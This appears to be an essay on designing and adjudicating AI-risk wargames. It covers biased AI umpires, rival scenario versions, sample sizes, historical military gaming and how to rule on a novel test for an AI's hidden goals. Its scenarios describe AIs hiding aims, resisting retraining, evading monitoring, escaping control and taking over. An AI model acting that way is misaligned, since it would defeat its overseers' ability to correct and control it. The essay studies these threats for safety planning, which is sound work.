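It isn't clear how much using models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Google models were with one another. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 judges to 3.8, but its majority verdicts were still slightly less accurate than those of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

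All these tests used questions with an accepted answer. The models' shared error could be larger for rulings on AI takeovers, because they were trained on the same arguments about something that hasn't happened. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Organisers should therefore count a panel of leading models as one umpire, or perhaps one and a half, and add a person with a different background before adding another model.

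### Should a model rule on what AI systems do?

The rulings that decide an AI wargame are often about the AI, such as whether an audit finds its hidden aim, whether it resists retraining, or whether it tells the truth when asked. An AI umpire would then be ruling on something much like itself, and renaming the companies doesn't hide that the actor is an AI system.

Tests of company loyalty don't show whether models also go easy on AI systems in general. A model might underrate deception by AI systems because its developer trained it to be reassuring, or predict deception too readily because it was trained on many stories about rogue machines. Epstein's exercise gives only weak evidence of leniency towards AI. On their first runs, several AI judges let the next generation of agents resume its predecessors' work more often than the rulebook did. When four of the judges were run again, three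 allowed this less often than before and one more often, so noise could explain much of the pattern.

Organisers could test for such a bias with pairs of orders that differ only in the actor. In one, an AI agent tries to copy files past a company's monitoring, and in the other an employee does. Different rulings on the two orders wouldn't prove bias, because agents and employees have different abilities. But if an AI umpire's rulings differed much more than those of human security specialists, the organisers would know which rulings it shouldn't make.

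Until someone has made that comparison, people should make the rulings on AI conduct themselves or take them from a table fixed before the game, and no model should rule on its own maker's orders. This adds little work, because a game may have only five or six such rulings, and a model can still handle the many others, such as how markets react or how long a legislature takes to pass a law. The organisers can also have the model estimate odds for the AI rulings after the game and publish them next to the odds the players faced.

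## Running rival versions of the same game

Even if an organiser solves every problem with umpires, the designer may still have largely settled how the game ends. Suppose each turn covers three months and superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, arrives nine months into the scenario, so the players have three turns. If proposing a treaty, negotiating it, ratifying it and starting inspections take one turn each, the treaty can't be working in time, however fairly the umpire rules. If the designer starts the story six months earlier, the same players have five turns, one more than the treaty needs.

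The designer's other choices can be as decisive. The makers of Intelligence Rising also had to choose how fast AI progresses, and faster progress leaves players fewer turns, just as a later start does. A game with only an American and a Chinese government has no third country to broker a deal. If the order sheet lists cyberattacks but not inspections of data centres, nobody learns whether inspections would have helped. If the game ends when two governments sign a pause, the result is recorded as a success, even though the pause might have collapsed a year later.

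Some designers deliberately build the outcome into the rules. In the plans for one successor to The Endgame, the AI team becomes virtually unstoppable once it reaches a high enough level, because the designer thinks a contest on equal terms would misrepresent the danger. The designer may be right, but if the AI usually won, that result would mostly reflect the rule.

League and Dawson changed the outcome of a game between AI models with a single instruction. The models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states avoided war in the first version and in the second, which gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have found the cause of escalation in such games. But a designer who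 had written only the third version would have had no reason to suspect that the instruction affected the outcome.

### Two games with opposite endings

Thomas Kwa played in two AI Futures exercises that differed mainly in which government was cautious. In the first, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, but it would not accept either the risk of extinction or American dominance of AI, and the AIs won easily.

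Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If China rejects an American proposal to pause, the United States can use its lead in computing power to win the race, accepting some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the first game, China made a counterproposal but couldn't even win over Brazil, which was afraid to oppose the United States. A cautious China, as in the second game, has much less to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about takeover.

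The contrast suggests that caution helps most when the leading country exercises it. Someone who saw only the first game might have concluded that one cautious great power was enough.

One game of each can't establish this, because other things could have produced the same endings. The AI's player draws the AI's goals at random, and in the second game the AI sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests didn't detect this power-seeking because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try the scenario again. China also had little time, since the story began about nine months before superintelligence.

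Chance could easily explain the result. If the humans had a 50 per cent chance of winning either version, the two games would end differently half the time, and with this same winner in each version a quarter of the time. Suppose the organisers ran four games of each version, and the humans won all four with a cautious United States and none with a cautious China. If the version made no difference, four wins in eight games would all fall in the cautious United States version only once in 70 times. Smaller differences take far more games to detect. If the humans' true chances of winning were 80 per cent in one version and 40 per cent in the other, the organisers would need more than 20 games of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

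Even 20 games of each version would not test an assumption that both share. For example, Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. If the AIs are too persuasive in both versions, comparing the results won't reveal it.

### A sceptic's version and a pessimist's version

To test such assumptions, organisers must first list the ones on which informed people disagree. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) systematically identified uncertain factors and used them to write five scenarios, including one in which AI capabilities plateau. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also asked an independent group of experts for feedback. An organiser could start from a similar list and ask both a sceptic and a pessimist about AI risk what is missing.

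The sceptic and the pessimist then each write a version of the game that they would defend in public. Their choices might look like this:

| Assumption | Sceptic's version | Pessimist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Slows after six months | Superintelligence after nine months |
| Chance that the leading AI is misaligned | 5% | 60% |
| Chance that an audit catches a misaligned AI | 60% | 15% |
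| AI's power to persuade | Similar to a good lobbyist's | Wins over most officials within a turn |
| Inspections during a pause | Catch most cheating | Miss most cheating |

Each author reads the other's draft and may object to anything that looks like a caricature. The organisers keep everything else the same, including the teams, the number and length of turns, the allowed orders and the umpires. They assign players to versions by lot, because players might otherwise choose the version whose author they know or agree with.

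Before the first game, the organisers write down which conclusions they will check and what would count as an instance of each. Suppose they run ten games of each version and get these results:

| Event | Sceptic's version | Pessimist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep training after a rival's accident | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Governments share their audit results | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| An AI takes control | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

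The first conclusion holds regardless of who wrote the game. The third depends on the author, so the organisers should report it only together with the pessimist's assumptions. It is unclear whether the second does too, because a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would appear about 18 per cent of the time even if the version made no difference. The equivalent figure for the gap in takeovers is about 1 per cent.

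A conclusion that holds in both versions could still be wrong, because two authors who disagree about AI can easily agree on which roles to include. Both versions have the same four teams, so the companies might keep training because nobody plays an insurer or a worried shareholder.

### Changing one assumption or the whole design

The pessimist's version differs from the sceptic's in five ways, so the organisers can't tell from the results which of the five matters. To find out, they can take the sceptic's game and change only the pace of progress, then only the odds of an audit, and so on. This kind of variation takes the least work and is the easiest to interpret, but it can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. For example, players might have just enough time to agree a treaty if the timetable is short or if the AI is very persuasive, but not if both are true.

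It also tests only the assumptions that someone thought to list, and an independent team can expose others. The organisers give that team the question, such as whether governments could stop a dangerous training run, and let it choose the roles, starting date, rules and ending without seeing the first design. If the second team includes a power company and the first never considered one, both teams learn from that difference before anyone plays.

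Independently designed games are harder to compare because they differ in dozens of ways at once. When two of them produce different results, the teams can swap one part at a time, for example by playing the first team's game with the second team's roles. As with umpires, a second team with the same outlook as the first adds little, because it may build much the same game.

Reviewing a game costs less than running rival versions of it. The independent board that Downes-Martin and colleagues wanted would also examine a game's objectives, assumptions, scenario and design. Reviewers might well notice that a role is missing, but they can't tell what a player in that role would have done.

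### How many games are enough?

Suppose an organiser runs ten games and none ends in catastrophe. It's tempting to report that catastrophe is unlikely. If each game has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance that ten in a row avoid it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 26 per cent. The limit falls slowly as the number of games rises.

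| Games without a catastrophe | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few organisers will ever run 299 games with people, so human-played games can't show that a disaster is rare by a safety engineer's standards. They can show that an outcome is common, and one convincing game may be enough to show that it is possible.

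The limit also applies only to the game as designed. A thousand games run with the sceptic's odds would give a very precise estimate of how often catastrophe occurs in the world the sceptic imagines. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one AI model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The reading gets more precise but stays wrong, and the same is true of repeating one designer's game.

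An organiser who can run 20 games should therefore usually split them between two versions. If no catastrophe occurred, 20 games of one version would lower the upper confidence limit on its probability to 14 per cent, while ten would leave it at 26 per cent. That loss of precision is small compared with the difference between no takeovers in ten games of one version and six in ten of the other, which the organiser would have missed by running only one.

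### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The best public example of this method comes from military gaming. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they ran 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They played the base scenario, which used the most likely value for each assumption, three times. In the other 21 runs they changed one or more assumptions. Testing every combination of the 25 assumptions they had identified as important would have taken about 33.5 million games, even with only two values for each.

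China lost decisively in two of the three base runs, and the third ended in a stalemate that leaned against it. The designers then made things harder for Taiwan. In all these pessimistic runs, they assumed that an American missile whose ability to hit ships at sea is uncertain could not do so. In some, they also delayed American mobilisation or slowed Taiwan's response. China clearly won none of the pessimistic runs, but several ended in stalemates, three of which leaned in its favour.

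These pessimistic runs (the study gives their number as 19 in one place and 18 in another) make the base result much more convincing. Three games without a Chinese victory are, on their own, consistent with a true Chinese win rate of up to 63 per cent. If assumptions that favour China never lower its chances, the pessimistic runs can count as extra tests of the base scenario, and the limit falls to about 13 per cent. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because some people played repeatedly and most games stopped after about three weeks of fighting.

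Cancian and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would overturn their result. China won when the United States stayed out, and also in a scenario they named Ragnarok, in which Japan refused the use of its bases and American bombers could not operate effectively. They could therefore conclude that the invasion would probably fail if Taiwan resisted, the United States joined within days, Japan allowed the use of its bases, and American forces had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. An AI study could aim for a similarly conditional conclusion. The pessimist could look for the fewest changes that would let humans keep control, and the sceptic for the fewest that would make them lose it.

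Repetition also protected the designers from a freak result. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the coast and invade at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet on the first turn. Cancian and colleagues write that if this had been the only game, it would have led to a badly mistaken conclusion.

The study has limits that its designers mostly acknowledge. They don't claim to have proved what caused each outcome, and most of the varied runs changed several things at once. The summary says the same rules applied throughout, but a later chapter reports slight changes after players pointed out mistakes. Project staff also judged how to score each ending.

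### Why an AI game can't copy the rules

The Taiwan game's rules rest on evidence that designers of AI wargames don't have. To estimate how many supersonic missiles would hit a group of warships, the team started with launch failures in the 1991 Gulf War, which suggested that 15 per cent would fail to launch. Two interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, would stop 91 per cent of the rest. Other defences would stop 70 per cent of the missiles that got through, and 10 per cent of those remaining would miss. That left about 2 per cent of the original missiles hitting a ship. The team then allowed for disastrous errors by either side and turned the result into a table for a twenty-sided die.

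A designer could write a similar chain for an AI that escapes its developer's control, with probabilities that it copies itself, that monitoring misses the copy and that it finds computers to run on. The arithmetic would look just as rigorous, but most of the numbers would be opinions. Cancian and colleagues had little history to draw on for cyberattacks and attacks on satellites, so they assumed that both would be moderately effective. Most of the important rules in an AI game would rest on similar assumptions.

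They also excluded any capability that a country had neither demonstrated nor made concrete plans to field. This rule kept imaginative players in check, but it would exclude the capabilities that a game about superintelligence depends on. They set political choices, such as whether Japan joined the war, before each run instead of letting the teams make them. In an AI game, those choices are much of what the organisers want to study.

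Test data can also mislead. The US Air Force expected one air-to-air missile to hit 92 per cent of the time, but in Vietnam it hit only 13 per cent. An audit that works well on today's models in a laboratory could do as badly in a crisis. The CSIS team addressed this doubt by running a variation in which ship defences worked much less well than advertised. Designers of AI wargames can do the same without any historical data.

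The disagreement between the CSIS games and the Pentagon's shows why rival designs need published assumptions. Public remarks about the Pentagon's classified games suggest that the United States does much worse in them than in the CSIS games. Cancian and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including umpires who rule from judgement and games that cover only the first few days of a war. Outsiders can't check these explanations because the Pentagon's assumptions are secret. More broadly, *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames* describes a field with no universal way to compare games, which makes results hard to reproduce. Two AI teams that publish their designs could at least find out where those designs differ.

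### Finding enough players

Organisers already repeat AI games many times, which counters the objection that these games need people who understand laboratories or governments and that such people won't give up 20 days. Intelligence Rising ran 43 times and the AI Futures exercise more than 30. If either project had split its sessions evenly between two versions from the start, it would have had at least 15 of each. CSIS followed its invasion study with 26 games about a blockade, described in *Lights Out?*.

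Only a few players need to be new in each game. The Taiwan games lasted a day, and a core group from the project could play alongside two to four outsiders. Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a week in which retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials took part. Twenty AI games with 12 seats each need 240 players if everyone is new, but only 80 outsiders if eight regulars play every time.

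Cancian and colleagues found that their core team tended to settle on the strategies it thought best, and that newcomers sometimes found better ones. Regular players also learn from one version what to expect in the next, so half the groups should play the sceptic's version first and half the pessimist's.

Organisers can save experts' time by using them only where their expertise matters. A game about how a national security adviser reacts to an escaped model needs people who have held similar jobs. Graduate students could probably show whether three turns are enough to negotiate a treaty. Automated replays can help organisers choose which assumptions to test with human players. Shorter games help too. One person who had played both The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from each.

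If there are only enough experts for two games, the organisers should still run one of each version. Two games are too few to show how often an outcome occurs, but the organisers can describe where the games diverged and which assumption the players blamed. That assumption should be the first to vary if more players become available.

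## Expert judgement where there is no precedent

However many versions of a game the organisers run, a player may try something that none of the designers thought of. If an AI company's team invents a new way to check a model's goals, neither the sceptic's version nor the pessimist's will have odds for it. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

- Rules can settle only the cases that their writers foresaw.
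- The moves that decide an AI crisis may be ones that nobody foresaw.
- Someone therefore has to rule on those moves from judgement.
- The people who know most about AI often hold strong views on its risks.

If all four statements are true, organisers must either let strong views influence the most important rulings or give those rulings to people who know less.

Brynen notes that rigid rules cover only circumstances the designer foresaw before play. This is true of most rows in a table of odds, but a default chance for unlisted actions, such as 25 per cent, sets the odds even for an action nobody foresaw. An umpire still has to decide what success would mean, and whether the proposed action is new or just a listed one, such as an audit, under another name.

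Nobody seems to have counted how often an unforeseen move decides an AI wargame. Most of the actions in published accounts, such as audits, thefts, treaties and nationalisations, are ones a designer could list in advance. Naval gaming offers some evidence that designers can foresee most moves. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who led the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He told the Naval War College that its games had covered everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks near the end. But Nimitz was praising his hosts, and the college had spent years gaming that one war. Designers of AI wargames have had far less practice, and what AI systems can do changes between one game and the next, so surprises probably matter more in their games.

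Someone has to rule on a question only if the game needs an answer to it. Organisers can sometimes play out both answers, or design the exercise so that it doesn't need one.

Well-informed people hold strong views on both sides of the debate about AI risk, so it is possible to pair umpires who disagree. Umpires can also judge many surprise moves without an opinion on AI risk. In Brynen's example, a player sent children with blankets to blind armed robots, and the umpire needed to know how the robots' sensors worked. The dilemma therefore arises only when the success of an unforeseen move depends on a disputed question about AI and the game requires a decision on whether the move succeeded.

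### The Prussian revolt against tables

Prussian officers had much the same argument in the 1870s. Their army had inherited a wargame from the 1820s that used dice and tables to calculate losses from the number of troops, the range and the terrain (Schuurman, 2019, *A Game of Contexts*).

Klemens Meckel, a veteran of the Franco-Prussian War, criticized these tables in 1873. His example was three platoons advancing across open ground against two in a strong defensive position. By the time the attackers arrive, they have lost a third of their men, so the two sides are equal in number and the attackers have a good chance under the rules. Meckel thought this was absurd, because the attackers' morale would suffer long before they had lost a third of their men. The whole attack was resolved in one calculation that left out what happened during the advance.

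Meckel wanted the umpire to stop after each stage, consider the state of the troops and choose which column of the table applied to the next roll. As an attack faltered, the umpire could move its odds from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest". Meckel also complained that the tables made games slow, though Schuurman points out that consulting them at every stage must have made games even slower.

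Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had run the general staff's intelligence section during the same war, went further in 1876. He argued in *The Tactical War Game* that umpires should decide outcomes from their own expertise, and he dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules. His model was the staff ride, in which officers led imaginary troops across real countryside. The umpire decided battles as he saw fit but had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards.

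Historians disagree about how widely German wargamers adopted this free style. Schuurman writes that most later German wargames followed Verdy. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, examined 18 sets of rules published between 1824 and 1903 and found that dice remained central. Only one set dropped them, and another left their use to the umpire. Both accounts could be right, because people who play without rules have little reason to publish any. Players had also departed from the rulebooks before Verdy wrote. Meckel observed that they had long been "emancipating themselves from the rules".

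### Does their case carry over?

Meckel and Verdy argued that the tables gave wrong results and that an experienced officer would know better. AI wargames also have plenty of doubtful tables, but the claim about experience doesn't apply to them. Meckel could remember how men behaved under fire. No umpire has seen an AI takeover, so one who thinks a table is wrong about takeovers can only offer another opinion.

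Even in Prussia, writers on the free game warned that it needed very good umpires. Some thought it suited the general staff, while ordinary regiments might do better with rules. An umpire ruling on an AI takeover has no precedent to draw on, so even a well-read one is closer to a regimental officer than to a member of the general staff.

The Prussian games also had a different purpose from discovery games about AI. Schuurman connects the Prussian games' success to mission tactics, a style of command in which a superior sets the aim and junior officers choose how to reach it. Mission tactics worked only if officers shared what one historian calls "a certain homogeneity of thinking", which wargames helped to produce. An umpire was therefore doing his job when he passed on the general staff's outlook, but doing the same in a discovery game about AI would give the players a shared bias.

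The best evidence for free umpiring comes from before the First World War. The German and Russian general staffs each used free games to test a campaign in East Prussia much like the one they fought in 1914, and they reached similar conclusions. Only the Germans acted on those conclusions, which some writers say partly explains their victory at Tannenberg. Agreement between two rival staffs is better evidence than agreement within one. But both staffs were reasoning about armies and terrain they knew well.

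Meckel's compromise is more useful for AI than Verdy's reform. To recover an escaped model, for example, a company has to find the copies, shut them down and confirm that none remain. The umpire could choose a column of odds for each stage based on what had happened so far, but could not invent a number. The designer would have to account for all the stages when setting the columns, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

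### What AI expertise is worth

The track record of AI forecasting mostly covers dates and test scores. In the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues described, the median specialist expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, expected it by 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the specialists expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

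Specialists revise their forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out, but the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave slightly earlier dates than the team's previous forecasts. One of the update's milestones is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

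Other forecasters use different milestones, so their dates are hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked a standing panel about a very demanding milestone. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's view, and in November a Digg report gave the view of Shane Legg, another co-founder.

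| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same assumption |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |

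Some of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could match a typical person long before it beat the best professionals in every occupation, because the later date depends on the occupation where AI takes longest. But Hassabis's milestone is demanding too, so definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap of some twenty years. Laboratory leaders see unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism about progress, and neither fact shows who is right.

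Organisers also cannot assume that generalists will always forecast slower progress than experts. They did in the mathematics forecast, but on the 2026 panel their median date was three years earlier than the experts'.

An umpire who borrows a figure from a survey should check the exact question behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, needed a correction over a question about how fast AI would progress. Panelists were asked to predict which scenario the panel would later choose as the best match, rather than how likely each scenario was.

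These forecasts provide little evidence about whether an audit works. A forecaster with a good record on dates might help a designer choose the pace of a game, but ruling on a new technique requires different knowledge. A specialist can explain what the technique measures, how long it would take and how similar methods have failed. Published results could support most of that explanation, but any estimate of the chance that the technique works on a far more capable model is closer to a guess.

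People who build such techniques for a living are probably the best source on how they fail, but have a stake in their success. Organisers can therefore ask these specialists how a proposal could fail, and get the odds from a table or from several people with different views.

### A new test for an AI's goals

Suppose that in the fourth turn the American company's team proposes such a technique. The team will train some copies of the company's model to have hidden aims, place all the copies in simulations where they seem to have escaped oversight, and look for differences in internal activity between the copies with hidden aims and the rest. It will then check the original model for the same signs. China's government says it will agree to a pause if the test works. The game's table gives ordinary audits a 25 per cent chance of finding a hidden aim, but it has no entry for a technique like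 this one.

The umpire should first separate what the test reports from whether the report is true, because the players would see only the report. If the model is harmless, the company gets a clean result unless there is a false alarm, and nobody needs to judge how well the test detects hidden aims. If the model has a hidden aim, the umpire has to decide whether the test finds it. The table shows five ways to decide, with illustrative odds.

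| Method | Chance that the test finds the aim | Where opinion still enters |
|---|---|---|
| Free ruling | 10% from one umpire, 60% from another | The whole number |
| Default probability | 25% | The default, and whether the test counts as new |
| Outside advice | 30%, the average of two advisers | The choice of advisers |
| Override with written reasons | 25% in the audit row, changed to anything from 15% to 35% | The size of the change |
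| Playing both outcomes | None needed | The choice of which action to split |

A free ruling takes seconds, and the umpire can reward a well-designed proposal. The copies with known aims are a strength because the company can check the test against them. But these two umpires would reach different outcomes on ten faces of a twenty-sided die.

A default probability removes that difference, but it also treats a careful proposal and a silly one alike. Teams can exploit it too. If a company renames its failed test each turn and tries again, four attempts at 25 per cent give it a 68 per cent chance of at least one success. The designer can prevent this by making one roll cover every technique of the same kind for the rest of the game.

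A deeper objection to rolling dice for something nobody understands is that dice are no substitute for the parts of reality a designer has left out. Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, reaches this conclusion in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He recalls a student game there in which a small fleet battered a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, against odds of about 3,000 to 1. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" the losing player complained. A default roll for the new test would use dice as just such a substitute. Its only advantage is that nobody chose the number with this company in mind, so organisers shouldn't report the result as evidence about verification.

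Umpires can sometimes consult outside advisers even in a game with half-hour turns. Developing a new test, for example, would take months in the game's world, so the umpire can announce that the results will arrive next turn and call the advisers while the players carry on. This doesn't work for actions with immediate effects, such as cutting off a data centre's power. The organisers should choose two advisers with different outlooks before the game, because an umpire who chooses one after hearing the proposal could pick someone likely to give a particular answer. Each adviser gets the written proposal without being told which team needs it to succeed, lists the ways it could fail, and only then estimates its chance of success.

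To override the odds in the audit row, the umpire must write down why this test deserves different ones. Writing the reasons before the roll is stricter than Verdy's practice of giving them afterwards, but a pessimist can still find good reasons for low odds. Limiting the size of the change is more effective. If umpires may move the row's 25 per cent by at most 10 points, two who would have ruled 10 and 60 per cent can go no further than 15 and 35. The limit also prevents a larger change when an umpire is right that the new test is far better than an ordinary audit.

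Organisers can avoid having to set odds by playing both outcomes. One group of players continues with a test that found the hidden aim, and another with a test that found nothing. The organisers can then compare what the company tells China in each case. The comparison doesn't show which case is likelier, and the work grows quickly, since three such splits would produce eight games. Separate groups are better than one group playing the turn twice, because players would remember the first result.

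For a one-day game, a limited override is a reasonable rule for most surprises that resemble something in the table, and the default can cover those that don't. Outside advice is worth the trouble when an important action takes time in the story. Organisers with enough players for a split should save it for one action that the ending depends on. The new test is a good candidate because China's agreement to pause depends on it.

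### Are the players' decisions the real finding?

Some wargamers would say that this effort to get rulings right is misdirected. At a conference recorded by Burns and colleagues, Pete Pellegrino of the Naval War College said that if you focus on the umpires' output instead of the players' decisions, you have "your eye on the wrong ball". On this view, a ruling only prompts the players' decisions. Compton and colleagues, from the same college, likewise find a game's value in the players' discussions. They want to know how commanders respond when a carrier sinks, and for that purpose it matters little whether the missile would really have sunk it.

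This argument is strong for AI games in particular. A game can show whether officials would trust a clean result from the company's new test, whom they would ask about it and whether they would share it with a rival. It can't show whether the test would work, because nobody involved knows. If the players include people who have held such officials' jobs, the organisers are observing something close to what they want to study. Findings about officials' behaviour can remain valid even if the umpire's ruling was slanted, provided readers know what the umpire told the players.

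The political scientist Reid Pauly gave a good example at the same conference, from his study of the records of American Cold War wargames in which senior policymakers took part. The policymakers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when it would have given them an advantage, and even when the game's controllers asked them directly. This pattern recurred across different scenarios, so it probably doesn't depend on any one ruling.

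An exception in the same records shows how a controllers' ruling can be mistaken for a players' decision. In one game, the team playing the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons. The team had drafted a strike order as a contingency, but the controllers never gave it the chance to confirm the order. Someone at the conference suggested that the strike was therefore a product of how the game worked, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

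Downes-Martin, by contrast, counts the focus on players' decisions among the main causes of unreliable results in games about novel problems. Rubel's account of the college's Global War Game in 2000 illustrates the danger. The controllers had a few experts play the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, these experts made quick, aggressive decisions that let the players strike first and win overwhelmingly. Fast, networked command was afterwards judged a very good thing, a conclusion Rubel considers invalid because no real leadership would have behaved that way. The players made their own decisions, but those decisions looked wise only because of how the controllers' experts played the leadership.

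An AI wargame could go wrong in the same way. If the umpire plays a White House that approves every request within minutes, companies that act fast will look well prepared.

Players' decisions are also biased. Rubel notes that players take more risks than they would in reality, since no lives are at stake and nothing follows the last turn. A team playing a company might gamble on a doubtful test at half past four because the game ends at five.

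If Pellegrino is right, organisers have a reason to control rulings more tightly. An experimenter who wants to know how people react to different prompts varies the prompts on purpose. An umpire who rules by likelihood and thinks verification nearly always fails will produce many observations of how governments respond to failure and almost none of how they respond to success. Organisers couldn't report that verification does nothing for cooperation if it had never worked in any of their games. They would have to give enough teams a clean result before they could report, for example, that most Chinese teams refused to pause after one. Downes-Martin's objection still applies to decisions late in a game, when each team is reacting to a long history of rulings that no other team has shared.

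In most AI games, outcomes are weaker findings than decisions. Rubel gives the outcome of a rigid game some weight if its rules represent reality well, because analysts can then work backwards from the ending to its causes. In free games, he writes, umpires sometimes start from the situation the organisers need and work out what must have happened to produce it. Such games can expose flaws in a plan but can't show who would win. An AI takeover game with rigid rules doesn't meet Rubel's condition, because nobody can yet show that its rules are valid.

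### Exercises with no rulings

If rulings serve only as prompts, organisers can write them in advance and do without an umpire. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, has a prewritten second turn. No umpire's opinion can affect what happens between the turns, and organisers can compare groups that faced nearly the same events.

However, the designer's opinion matters more. RAND's story puts rogue AI agents behind the cyberattack in every run, so the exercise offers no evidence of how likely such an attack is. It also can't show whether any group's response would have worked, but its design suits a study of how officials reason under uncertainty.

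An article from CIMSEC, a centre for the study of maritime security, argues that merely discussing a capability is a legitimate way to include it in a game. Its example is cyber warfare, which it calls complex, new and poorly understood. Methods for verifying an AI's goals also fit that description.

Rubel writes that an event whose only data are what the participants said isn't a war game, and that its results deserve less standing. He describes a military organisation that combined the results of many games by giving more weight to findings that recurred. In practice, it was counting experts' comments. The same senior people tended to attend game after game, so one person's agenda could become a recurring finding. AI wargaming could easily repeat this mistake because it draws on a small circle of specialists.

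His standard seems too strict for an exercise like RAND's, where a group has to agree on a recommendation rather than just exchange views. But a recommendation is easy to make when the group doesn't have to deal with the consequences. A committee can advise shutting down every large data centre without facing the companies, the courts or a rival government in the next turn.

Organisers can use the same approach for the company's new test. They give one committee a clean report and another a report of a hidden aim, and ask each whether training should resume. However, ideas that the organisers didn't anticipate when writing the script can't affect what happens next. If a participant had invented the test during the game, the prepared second turn would have gone ahead as if nobody had proposed it.

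Players' new ideas are still worth recording, because specialists can spend weeks after the exercise considering how each might fail, instead of minutes during it. Compton and colleagues describe forums at which military and scientific experts agree on the odds for common engagements before a naval game begins. Organisers of AI wargames could take their players' ideas to a similar meeting and add the most plausible ones to the next game's table of odds.
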